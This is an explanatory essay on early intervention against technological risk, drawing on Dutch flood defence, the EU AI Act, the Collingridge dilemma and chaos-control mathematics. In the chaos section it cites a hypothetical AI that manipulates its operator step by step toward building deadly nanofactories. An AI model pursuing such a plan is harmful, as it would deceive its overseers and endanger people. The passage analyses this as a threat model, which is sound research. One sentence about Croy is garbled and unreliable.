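# Can early intervention reduce risks from an unpredictable technology transition?

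## The question and the terms it needs

Early intervention against a technological risk means acting before the harm, or clear evidence of it, has appeared. People argue for it most often during a technology transition, a period in which a new technology makes large-scale changes to how a society works. Some transitions may carry a small chance of very large harm, and nobody can forecast in detail how they will go. Can acting early still lower such a risk, or is it wasted, misdirected or even harmful?

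The answer depends a good deal on what people don't know, as two European cases show. On 1 February 1953 the North Sea broke the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The engineer Johan van Veen had warned since the late 1930s that the defences were inadequate. After the flood the government appointed a committee, and the mathematician Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, worked out how high to build the new dikes. He used the yearly chance of the sea passing a given level, the value of the land behind the dike and the cost of each extra metre of height, so he did not need to know when the next great flood would come. For the most valuable area, Central Holland, this kind of analysis produced a standard of one flood in 10,000 years, according to Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards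 for the Netherlands*.

The second case is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. It "barely mentioned" general-purpose systems such as chatbots, Courthouse News reported in 2023, and lawmakers were unsure whether to include them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, they hurried to add language on such systems. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, says it had already pointed out the gap in the public consultation of August 2021, according to its account in Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

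Unlike the Dutch engineers, who knew what water does to a polder but not when a flood would come, the drafters in Brussels expected the change soon but had no settled idea of what they were regulating.

### Three kinds of early intervention

Restricting a technology means forbidding it, delaying it or attaching conditions to it. In the 1970s, biologists paused the first experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The United States later suspended funding for studies that sought to make lethal influenza viruses spread among mammals. Parson discusses both cases in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

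Steering a technology's direction means changing which version of it people build, or which part comes first. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one such strategy, called differential technological development, which involves slowing the harmful applications and speeding up those that protect against them.

Building the capacity to respond means preparing society for trouble without trying to change the technology's path. Examples include dikes, monitoring, trained staff, backup systems and the legal authority to step in. Parson attributes much of the safety record of civil aviation and nuclear power to this kind of preparation. Engineers could not identify every way such complex systems could lead to disaster, so they built redundancy into the equipment, procedures and training.

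A single law can restrict, steer and build spare capacity, but each can fail differently. A restriction aimed at the wrong use gives up benefits without reducing the danger. Steering can push developers onto the worse path. Spare capacity mostly fails by going unused or being the wrong kind, which costs money but usually rules out fewer later options.

### Rare, high-impact risk

A rare, high-impact risk is an unlikely harm whose consequences would be very large and often irreversible. Van Dantzig's figures show why low probability alone is not enough reason to put other problems first.

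At the cautious end of his estimates, the goods behind the dikes were worth 10 billion guilders, and the yearly chance of the sea passing the existing safe level was 0.0038, or about 1 in 260. The expected loss, probability times value, was 38 million guilders a year. Another metre of dike cost 42 million guilders, leaving aside a fixed cost for starting work, and cut the chance by a factor of about 13, reducing the expected loss to roughly 2.8 million a year. A one-time payment of 42 million therefore cut the expected loss by about 35 million a year, even though the old dike would have held in almost any year. If the flood were ten times rarer, at 1 in 2,600, the saving would drop to about 3.5 million a year, and the metre would still pay for itself in about twelve years, before interest.

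In its simplest form, the best amount $X$ by which to raise the dike is

$$X = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, p_0 V}{r k}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the present yearly chance of a flood, $V$ the value at stake, $k$ the cost per metre, $r$ the interest rate and $\alpha$ the rate at which the chance falls with height. Probability and value enter only as a product, so a small $p_0$ can always meet a $V$ large enough to outweigh it. They also sit inside a logarithm. With $\alpha = 2.6$ per metre and $r$ at 2% (interest net of growth in wealth), making the flood ten times rarer shrinks the best heightening from about 1.8 metres to a little under one. It does not shrink it to nothing.

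This reasoning has two limits. First, Van Dantzig treated the problem as one of insurance and assumed that workers would repair a broken dike by the next year. If a harm ends the society, there is no next year, and an average over many years means less. Second, the probability can be hard to estimate. Dutch engineers had tide records going back to 1888. Parson recounts that when a few physicists worried that new particle colliders might set off a process that destroyed the Earth, experts could offer only very weak upper bounds on the chance. Multiplying such a bound by the loss of everyone alive can justify almost any expense.

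Even with good records, protection can end up in the wrong place. In 2008, a second Dutch committee recommended making the country's protection standards at least ten times stricter everywhere, but it did not analyze the costs and benefits. When Kind did, he found support for stricter standards mainly along the Rhine and the Meuse, while many coastal standards already looked relatively high.

### Four sources of unpredictability

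"Unpredictable" covers at least four conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sensitive dependence means that tiny differences in a system's starting state grow into large differences later, even if the system has no randomness and its rules are fully known. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, according to the essay *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*. The statistics of such a system are often still predictable. Forecasters cannot predict the weather on a particular day next month, but they know the averages for the month. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes this point about chaotic systems generally.

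Random shocks come from outside the system under study. A storm is a shock to a dike engineer, but to a meteorologist it results from the atmosphere's sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Whether an event counts as a shock or as a product of sensitive dependence therefore depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. The two are also often hard to distinguish in data. AI Impacts notes that chaos is hard to tell from noise in recordings of electrical activity from a whole brain. The distinction may not matter much for planning, provided the frequencies of events stay stable.

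Ignorance of the right model is worse, because then the frequencies themselves are in doubt. The Dutch tide records fitted a simple curve on which every 21 centimetres of extra height halved the chance of a flood. But the highest floods were consistently above the curve, which suggested that a different type of storm caused them. When statisticians analysed one such group of storms separately, the halving height was 25 centimetres. A flood two metres above a level of known frequency is about 740 times rarer than that level under the first figure and about 260 times rarer under the second. Van Dantzig conceded that nobody had grounds to assume the extrapolation would hold in the long run. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam calls Van Dantzig's economic solution "both incomplete and wrong", despite its half a century of use.

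Genuine novelty means that nobody has identified the factor that turns out to matter. Industry had long treated chlorofluorocarbons as benign when Molina and Rowland worked out in 1974 that chlorine from them could destroy stratospheric ozone. Even a careful assessment of the known hazards would have missed this. Parson distinguishes new technologies from newly discovered mechanisms of harm. A new technology often does its damage by old routes, such as combustion gases or toxic waste, which regulators can project well enough. A newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts delay and conflict better than a new technology does.

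Deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities, usually comes from novelty and ignorance of the model. A technology transition plausibly involves all four conditions at once.

### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, set out the standard version of the timing problem. Society can easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, a government in 1908 could have altered the car's design or use without much trouble, but nobody could foresee leaded petrol and polluted air. Decades later the problems were obvious, but changing the car meant changing much else.

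As Croy (1996) sets out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing about them and being able to change the technology. Attempts to control it by early prediction fail because the predictions are unreliable, and waiting to react fails because the technology has become rigid by then. This rigidity comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the first, so that changing one means changing many. Parson adds that people and firms also acquire an interest in keeping things as they are. In its extreme form, entrenchment becomes lock-in, where reversing an early choice costs too much for anyone to try.

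To keep control possible, Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this favours many small units over a few giant ones, and low fixed costs over heavy investment that would be lost if people changed their minds. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes a similar approach, which is to make regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence. It also describes a quite different one, which is to study early on which futures a technology might lead to and how people would react to them.

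Croy has what seems to me-free readers of Collingridge the awkward reply.

 

Croy objects that Collingridge's remedy, keeping technology corrigible, requires some of the foresight that Collingridge says is missing. Corrigibility costs money, and in the early days nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for. Someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have priced a system for monitoring it. Croy's answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, applies Collingridge's dilemma to the timing of AI rules and observes that AI mostly transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. In AI policy, a version of the dilemma is called the "evidence dilemma".

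The historical record is also evidence against reading the dilemma as proof that trying to control technology is futile. Parson finds many risks that industrial democracies brought under control, usually late. In the most extreme cases, the research went ahead and nothing bad happened, which he cautions could be due to either good assessment or luck. The dilemma also rests on assumptions that can fail. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

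### The argument for acting early

The case for early intervention combines four premises, each open to a serious doubt.

1. Early changes have large effects. (A system that amplifies a deliberate push amplifies accidents too, and commercial pressure may bring a technology to much the same place whatever anyone did at the start.)
2. We can tell which changes help. (Knowing that an action will matter is different from knowing that it will matter for the better.)
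3. The effects last. (Rivals, successors and events can undo them: the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, two years before the Act takes full effect.)
4. Waiting costs more than acting. (Waiting brings knowledge and has option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, so early action has to beat a better-informed action later, and not merely inaction.)

If all four hold, acting early lowers the risk with acceptable downsides. The first two are in tension, because the more a system magnifies small changes, the more an early intervention can achieve and the harder its effects are to predict. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) responds by treating AI policies as "perturbations" to test and revise. Strictly, a perturbation is a one-time change to a system's state that leaves its rules unchanged, whereas a law that stays in force is a parameter change, a lasting change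 to the conditions under which the system runs. A parameter change can alter how often floods or accidents happen even if no one can predict individual ones.

The three kinds of intervention also depend on the premises to different degrees. A ban on a particular use depends heavily on the second premise, because whoever imposes it has to pick the right use in advance. Building a new dike depends only on water coming over the old one someday and the new one still standing when it does.

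## What chaos makes unpredictable and what it leaves predictable

Sensitive dependence has the most exact theory of the four sources of unpredictability, and Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across it by accident. Around 1960 he was running a simplified 12-variable model of the atmosphere on a computer. To look at one stretch of simulated weather more closely, he stopped the machine, typed in numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. About an hour later it had simulated two months of weather, and the new output looked nothing like the old. The printout had rounded each number to three decimal places, while the machine calculated with more, and the tiny difference had doubled about every four simulated days until it dominated the results. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reproduces his account.

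Lorenz then looked for the simplest model that behaved this way. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, settled on three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below:

$$\dot X = -\sigma X + \sigma Y, \qquad \dot Y = -XZ + rX - Y, \qquad \dot Z = XY - bZ$$

$X$ is the strength of the circulation, $Y$ the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and $Z$ a measure of how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line. $r$ represents how strongly the fluid is heated. The equations contain no randomness, but with $\sigma = 10$, $b = 8/3$ and $r = 28$, the solution circles one point for a while, crosses over to circle another, and keeps switching between them at irregular intervals without ever repeating itself.

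Lorenz noticed that the peak of $Z$ on one circuit almost determines the peak on the next, and he idealised the relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The next number is twice the current one if the current one is below one half, and 2 minus twice the current one if it is above. Either way, an error in the number doubles with every circuit. Someone who knows the first number to ten binary digits, or about three decimal places, therefore loses one digit of precision per circuit and has no useful information about the number after ten circuits.

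### The predictability horizon

In a chaotic system a small initial error $\delta_0$ grows, on average, exponentially:

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The growth rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a system with a positive one has sensitive dependence. Suppose a forecast is useful as long as its error stays below some tolerance $\Delta$. It stops being useful at the time $T$ when $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Dividing by $\delta_0$ and taking logarithms gives

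$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ is about as large as the system's ordinary variation, $T$ is roughly the predictability horizon, after which the forecast is no better than predicting the long-run average.

Errors in Lorenz's 12-variable model doubled every four days, so $\lambda$ was about 0.17 per day. An error of one part in a thousand needs ten doublings, or 40 days, to reach full size, which fits his recollection that all resemblance disappeared "somewhere in the second month". Making the starting values ten times more precise would have extended the forecast by about 13 days, and each further tenfold improvement would have added the same amount.

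Pinball shows how short the horizon can be. Heninger (2023) worked out a simplified game for the research group AI Impacts, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius $R = 2$ cm, set at least $L = 5$ cm apart. Take two paths that approach a disk in parallel, a tiny distance $db$ apart. They hit the curved surface at slightly different angles, $\theta$ and $\theta + d\theta$, where $db = R\cos\theta\, d\theta$. A bounce turns the ball through twice the angle, so the paths leave at an angle of $2\,d\theta$ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, their separation is at least

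$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db$$

After $N$ bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least $5^N$. An initial error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring the ball's position ten times more precisely would let us predict $\ln 10 / \ln 5$, or about 1.4, more bounces. Below the width of an atom, better measurement stops helping because, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring position more precisely makes the velocity less certain.

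The formula gives an average. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) shows that in Lorenz's three-variable model, a small ring of possible starting states can keep its size, stretch into a banana shape or spread over the whole range of behaviour, depending on where it starts. The weather can therefore be predicted much further ahead on some days than on others. Forecasters estimate how far ahead they can predict on a given day by running many forecasts from slightly different starting states.

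### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. The figure goes back to Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate. If the horizon formula alone determined this limit, better instruments could always extend it a little.

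In 1969 Lorenz proposed that it is hard. For fluids with motions of many sizes, he suggested, the horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer explains why with an example. Suppose a weather model is accurate for seven days, and its grid is then made twice as fine. The model now captures smaller motions, but errors in those grow twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

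$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, put this in terms of a growth rate that depends on the size of the error. The horizon formula requires both $\delta_0$ and $\Delta$ to be very small. In a turbulent fluid, "very small" means smaller than the speed of the tiniest eddies, and weather forecasters never get near that. For larger errors the horizon is approximately

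$$T \approx T_0\,\frac{\Delta^2 - \delta_0^2}{U_0^2}$$

where $U_0$ is the typical speed of the largest eddies and $T_0$ the time they take to turn over. With the tolerance set at $U_0$, an initial error of a tenth of $U_0$ already gives 99% of the longest possible horizon. To get beyond that, one would need an initial error so small that, for ordinary wind, it has more than 13,000 zeros after the decimal point. The random heat motion of air molecules gets in the way long before then.

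This argument is physical and backed by simulations, but in 2024 Palmer wrote that no one knew whether the limit is a rigorous property of the equations of fluid motion. The number of days is also less settled than the phrase "two-week limit" suggests. Vonich and Hakim list estimates of about 15 days for the middle latitudes if initial errors were a tenth of today's, 17 days in detailed simulations, more than 20 in the tropics and up to about 23 for the average of many forecasts.

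Machine-learning models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion, have reopened the question of whether the two-week limit is real. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested one of them, Pangu-Weather, by running pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states to see how they diverged. With differences as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather behaved much like a conventional model. When they made the differences a thousand times smaller, the conventional model showed the explosive early growth that Lorenz's 1969 argument predicts, but Pangu-Weather did not. Sidik (2023), in *AI meets its match*, notes that this does little harm to present forecasts, because measurement errors still limit them more than the butterfly effect does. But it casts doubt on using such models to test the two-week limit.

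In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran the GraphCast weather model from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, they repeatedly compared the forecast with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill to about 33 days. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

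But nobody can do this in advance, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather to be forecast. The starting states may also have been compensating for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim fed them to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone, adjusted GraphCast to fit each stretch of weather, and got a similar improvement. So the long-range skill can't be attributed to better knowledge of the atmosphere's starting state alone. It's still some evidence that large weather patterns are less sensitive to small ones than Lorenz thought, but it doesn't extend the practical limit of forecasting.

 

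*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why machine-learning models forecast so well while missing the butterfly effect. The training data leave out fast, small motions, so a model learns the average influence of those motions on the large patterns but does not reproduce their rapid error growth. The group tested this on a toy system, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables at coarse time steps forecast them about seven times better than networks given everything. The networks given everything behaved more like the true system, including its butterfly effect.

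They found the same pattern in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for 2.0 days. Part of that drop could be ordinary model error accumulating, since the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and produces small-scale variation that its training data barely contain. The toy system, which is cleaner evidence, suggests that leaving out detail can improve a forecast of the broad pattern. However, the group warns that the missing detail may also be why these models struggle with unprecedented extremes.

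### What stays predictable

Lorenz remarked in 1963 that the statistics of turbulence are often regular even though the details are not. In his own model, for example, every path ends up in the same bounded region and traces the same two-lobed shape, so the long-run averages of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ hardly depend on where the path began. Motter and Campbell point out that the run with rounded numbers was just as representative of the model's weather as the original run.

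The frequency of extremes is predictable in the same way, but it takes longer to learn. In the 6,000 steps that Lorenz published, $Z$ peaks about 80 times and passes 43 only four times, once because of how he started the run. Nobody could have predicted far ahead which circuits would pass 43. Four events are too few to estimate a frequency reliably. Researchers can run a model for longer to get more, but the Dutch engineers could not do that with the North Sea.

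The third thing that remains predictable is the response to a lasting change in conditions. In Lorenz's equations, the fluid comes to rest if $r$ is below 1. Between 1 and 24.74, a steady circulation can withstand small disturbances. Above 24.74 it cannot, and at 28 the motion is chaotic. Someone who can't predict the fluid's motion an hour ahead can still predict that turning the heat down far enough will bring it to rest. Similarly, July in the Netherlands is reliably warmer than January because the Earth's tilt changes how much sunlight arrives. A lasting rise in greenhouse gases also changes the conditions, so climate scientists can estimate its effect on averages and extremes without forecasting any particular day.

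A single perturbation of the fluid changes which circuits have the high peaks, but not how often those peaks occur in the long run. Changing the parameter $r$ can alter that frequency or eliminate the high peaks.

The response may not be gradual, however. Motter and Campbell describe how a system's behaviour can change suddenly when a parameter crosses a threshold, as when a heated fluid starts to circulate. Past averages are then a poor guide to behaviour beyond the threshold. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work in which simplified data-driven models with missing variables failed to reproduce the response to changed conditions, so prediction also requires a model that includes the right causes.

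Some chaotic systems do not have stable statistics. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics drift unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different patterns depending on how it starts. A strongly damped pendulum driven by a regular force is a simple system with more than one possible outcome, since it ends up rotating either clockwise or anticlockwise. Near the intricate boundary between the starting conditions that lead to each direction, a tiny difference decides which one results. A single nudge near that boundary can have a permanent effect, but it may be impossible to tell beforehand which way to nudge.

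### Does chaos cap what any intelligence can foresee?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some predictions are beyond any intelligence that obeys the laws of physics, even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power. Thinking harder cannot lower a system's Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow, or remove the uncertainty that quantum effects and heat put into its starting state. Better measurement helps only logarithmically, so each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

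As a claim about the exact states of systems known to be chaotic, this is correct.

How much chaos limits prediction depends on facts outside the mathematics, including whether the thing to be predicted is chaotic at the scale that matters. Heninger and Johnson are most interested in the human brain, where single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically or not, depending on circumstances. They say it is at least partly unsolved whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty into different behaviour. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable "clearly false", since people can foresee some of it long in advance.

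How far people are below the physical ceiling on prediction also matters. A pinball launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of three or four bounces. The ceiling of 12 bounces is low, but it still allows forecasts to reach more than three times as far.

The step from limits on forecasting to limits on achieving goals is weaker. Heninger concludes that chaos puts a ceiling on a player's abilities, and a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* called this a "complete non-sequitur". The best evidence for the commenter is in the essay. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the board where nobody can predict it. The 12-bounce limit is therefore a poor guide to their scores. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another commenter made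 the same point about weather, which people not only forecast but also develop ways of handling, whatever comes. Someone who can keep observing and correcting a system needs only short forecasts.

AI Impacts thinks humans aided by narrow AI are unlikely to match a superintelligence, even where chaos limits prediction. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued that such humans could compete, because intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones when detailed prediction fails and everyone falls back on rules of thumb. AI Impacts responds that many things humans do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and that good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to find.

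Chaos is a problem for plans that depend on a long chain of exact events. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that says something to its operator, slightly changing the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation and eventually leading to the construction of deadly nanofactories. If any event in the chain depends on a chaotic system, no planner can foresee the events that follow. A person who funds a particular researcher today to bring about a particular meeting in fifteen years has the same problem, if technology development is chaotic in this sense.

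## Steering a chaotic system without long-range forecasts

Readers who objected to Heninger's pinball essay mostly accepted the physics. They pointed out that skilled players avoid the chaotic parts of the board, and argued that anyone who can react fast enough hardly needs a long forecast. One of them described speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention as substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of another. In a fusion reactor, for example, the hot plasma is turbulent and would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems hold it in place because they react quickly.

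Feedback control means repeatedly observing a system and correcting it in response. It still requires forecasts, but they only have to reach far enough ahead for the next correction to take effect. A pinball player, for example, has to predict when to flip, even if only a fraction of a second ahead. So another reader went too far in claiming that how hard a system is to predict has nothing to do with how hard it is to control.

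In 2021, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modeled a decision maker who keeps adjusting to a changing environment, with a cost for each adjustment. They found that short-range prediction can matter much more than long-range prediction, even when adjustment costs are high and the distant future is very uncertain.

Long-range forecasts matter less when people can keep adjusting. Suppose someone follows a moving target and tries to minimize a total penalty, which in each period is the square of the miss plus the square of the distance moved. The best plan gives the forecast for each further period only 38% of the weight of the one before, even if the person cares about the future as much as the present. If the penalty for moving is ten times as large, the figure is 73%, and a forecast ten periods ahead gets about 4% of the weight of the target's present position. Long-range forecasts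 become valuable again if adjustment will be impossible after some point, because the last choice before then affects every later period.

### Less force, more information

The trade between force and information is easiest to see in a system simple enough to work out by hand. Take the rule

$$x \to 2x \bmod 1$$

which means: double the number and drop whatever stands before the decimal point. It is a close relative of the rule Lorenz idealised from his fluid model, and errors double at every step. Let the harmful event be a value below 0.01. Over a long run the values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the event happens on 1% of steps.

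A random nudge leaves the probability of the event at 1%, because evenly spread values are still evenly spread after a random shift. The nudge prevents some events and causes as many others.

An aimed nudge can do much better. Suppose the present value is 0.3594375. The next six values are 0.718875, 0.43775, 0.8755, 0.751, 0.502 and 0.004, and the last of these is a harmful event. Someone who waits until the last moment has to push the value up by 0.006 to get it out of the danger zone. Someone who acts six steps earlier can use a push 64 times smaller, a little under 0.0001, because the system doubles it six times on the way. In general, a nudge $k$ steps ahead need only be about

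$$\frac{0.01}{2^k}$$

to move the outcome by the full width of the danger zone.

But measurement errors also double at each step. Aiming a nudge requires knowing the present value to within about the size of the nudge, because otherwise the forecast will be too inaccurate. If measurements can be off by 0.0001, the forecast error $k$ steps ahead is $0.0001 \times 2^k$. This error reaches the width of the danger zone, 0.01, when $2^k = 100$, or after about 6.6 steps, so a nudge can be aimed about six steps ahead.

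| Steps of lead | Nudge that moves the outcome by 0.01 | Forecast error, if measurements are off by 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.00125 | 0.0008 |
| 6 | 0.00016 | 0.0064 |
| 7 | 0.00008 | 0.0128 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.1024 |

In the example, a person who measures 0.3594375 with this error knows only that the value six steps later will be within 0.0064 of 0.004. (A value just below 0 comes out just below 1, which is harmless.) A nudge of 0.0002, twice the measurement error, moves that whole range to between 0.0104 and 0.0232, so it averts the event whatever the true starting value was. Acting even earlier would not allow a much smaller nudge, because a nudge smaller than the measurement error isn't guaranteed to avert an event that the central forecast shows.

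Acting earlier also brings more false alarms. A forecast ten steps ahead would show a possible event about a fifth of the time, although events happen on only one step in a hundred. At thirteen steps, the forecast cannot rule out any outcome, and an aimed nudge is no better than a random one.

Intervening one step earlier therefore halves the force needed but requires knowing the system's state to one more binary digit. The first premise of the case for early intervention, that early changes have large effects, is true of a chaotic system, but someone can use those effects to steer it only if they know its present state extremely well.

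Finkel (2026), in *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations*, derived the same arithmetic for a different purpose. Climate scientists want to simulate more rare extremes than a model produces on its own. One way is to take an extreme the model has produced, go back some steps, nudge the state slightly and run the model again. Finkel's answer is to go back by the time a nudge takes to grow to the size of the event. For the rule that Lorenz idealised, a nudge of $2^{-14}$ and an event with probability $2^{-9}$ give a lead of 14 − 9 = 5 steps.

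With less lead than that, the reruns were too similar to the original to be informative, and with more lead, fewer of them were still extreme. Each extra step of lead from five to ten roughly halved the share that were, and beyond ten steps almost none were.

Nearly any nudge given early enough averted the extreme in this experiment, but Finkel knew from the first run that an extreme was coming. Someone without that knowledge would also nudge ordinary states, and would push as many states into the danger zone as out of it.

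### Changing the rule

A parameter change needs no forecast of this kind. Replace the doubling rule with

$$x \to 0.01 + 0.99\,(2x \bmod 1)$$

and the value can never again fall below 0.01. The new system is still chaotic. Errors grow by a factor of 1.98 at each step instead of 2, so nobody can predict it noticeably better than before, but the harmful event has disappeared. A milder option is to leave the rule alone and move the threshold, which is roughly what a dike does. If the harm begins only below 0.001, it happens a tenth as often.

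Changing the parameter requires no measurements, but it takes on the order of a thousand times as much total adjustment as aimed nudges. It shifts the value by an average of 0.005 at every step, whereas the aimed nudge was 0.0002, and a controller watching six steps ahead would need one on only about 2% of steps.

An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough. The commenter in the pinball dispute offered this as an example of crude but fast control, but the vibration doesn't respond to the pendulum's position. It changes the conditions so that upright becomes stable, as turning down the heat brings Lorenz's fluid to rest.

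Someone who changes a parameter needs to know whether the change will make the event more or less frequent, and whether it will create new problems elsewhere. They do not need to know the system's current state.

### The control of chaos

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small corrections could make a chaotic system behave regularly. Their method uses the infinitely many regular but unstable cycles within chaotic motion. The system passes close to one of these cycles and then drifts off. The controller picks a cycle with good properties and waits until the system comes near it. It then measures how far off the system is and slightly adjusts a setting, such as a voltage, so that the next pass falls on a path leading back to the cycle. The controller repeats these measurements and adjustments indefinitely. Each adjustment is brief and depends on the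 latest measurement, so the method is feedback control and not a lasting change to the setting.

The doubling rule has such a cycle, in which 1/3 goes to 2/3 and 2/3 goes back to 1/3. Suppose the value is close to this cycle, measurements are again off by at most 0.0001, and the controller subtracts the measured deviation at each step. This leaves a deviation of at most 0.0001, which grows to at most 0.0002 by the next step. Measurement error can add another 0.0001, so no correction has to exceed 0.0003. As long as the corrections continue, the value stays near 1/3 or 2/3 and never falls below 0.01, although the controller forecasts only one step ahead.

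Control in this example has two drawbacks. If the largest possible nudge is 0.001, control can't begin until the value comes within 0.001 of the cycle, which takes 250 steps on average. By then, the harmful event will typically have occurred two or three times. Also, if the corrections stop, the system returns to its earlier chaotic behavior after about a dozen steps.

### Control simulation experiments

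Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried this kind of steering on Lorenz's three-variable fluid model. The model's state traces out two lobes, often called the wings of a butterfly, and the goal was to keep it in one wing. One simulation stands in for nature, and the controller, like a weather forecaster, has only imperfect measurements of it. Each cycle of the experiment runs as follows.

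1. Every eight time steps, the controller receives a measurement of all three variables, each with a random error of about 1.4.
2. It combines the measurement with its earlier forecasts, which brings the typical error down to 0.32.
3. It runs three forecasts from slightly different starting states.
4. If any of them crosses into the other wing, the controller takes one forecast that crosses and one that does not. It scales the difference between them to a small fixed size and uses the result to nudge the simulated nature at each of the next seven steps.
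5. A new measurement arrives and the cycle starts again.

One circuit of a wing takes about 75 steps, and without control the system switches wings after 2.3 circuits on average. Each run lasted 1,000 cycles, or 8,000 steps, long enough for an uncontrolled system to switch more than 40 times. A run counted as a success only if the system never switched wings. Miyoshi and Sun did 40 runs for each combination of forecast length and nudge size.

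With forecasts four circuits long, 39 of the 40 runs succeeded with nudges of 0.03 to 0.05, and 33 succeeded with nudges of 0.1 or 0.2. The "at least 80%" in Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* is the share of runs that succeeded completely, which is a stricter test than staying in one wing 80% of the time, as the article described it. Random nudges were ineffective. Forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits rarely worked, probably because they showed a crossing too late.

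A nudge of 0.05 is tiny compared with the measurement error of 1.4. But the seven nudges in a cycle can add up to as much as 0.35, which is about the size of the 0.32 error that remains after step 2. This fits the result for the doubling rule, where a nudge had to be about as large as the uncertainty about the present state.

Larger nudges often did worse, and at 0.4 or 0.5 only about half the runs succeeded. Miyoshi and Sun attributed this partly to false alarms, which triggered unnecessary nudges that were harmless when small but did damage above 0.2. They also found that the controlled system moved only about half as far per step as the uncontrolled one, which suggests that the nudges had moved it into calmer regions.

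Over four circuits, errors in this system grow about fifteenfold, from 0.32 to roughly 5, while the centres of the two wings are 17 apart. The original method's four-circuit forecast therefore covers a good part of the period over which anyone could predict the model at all.

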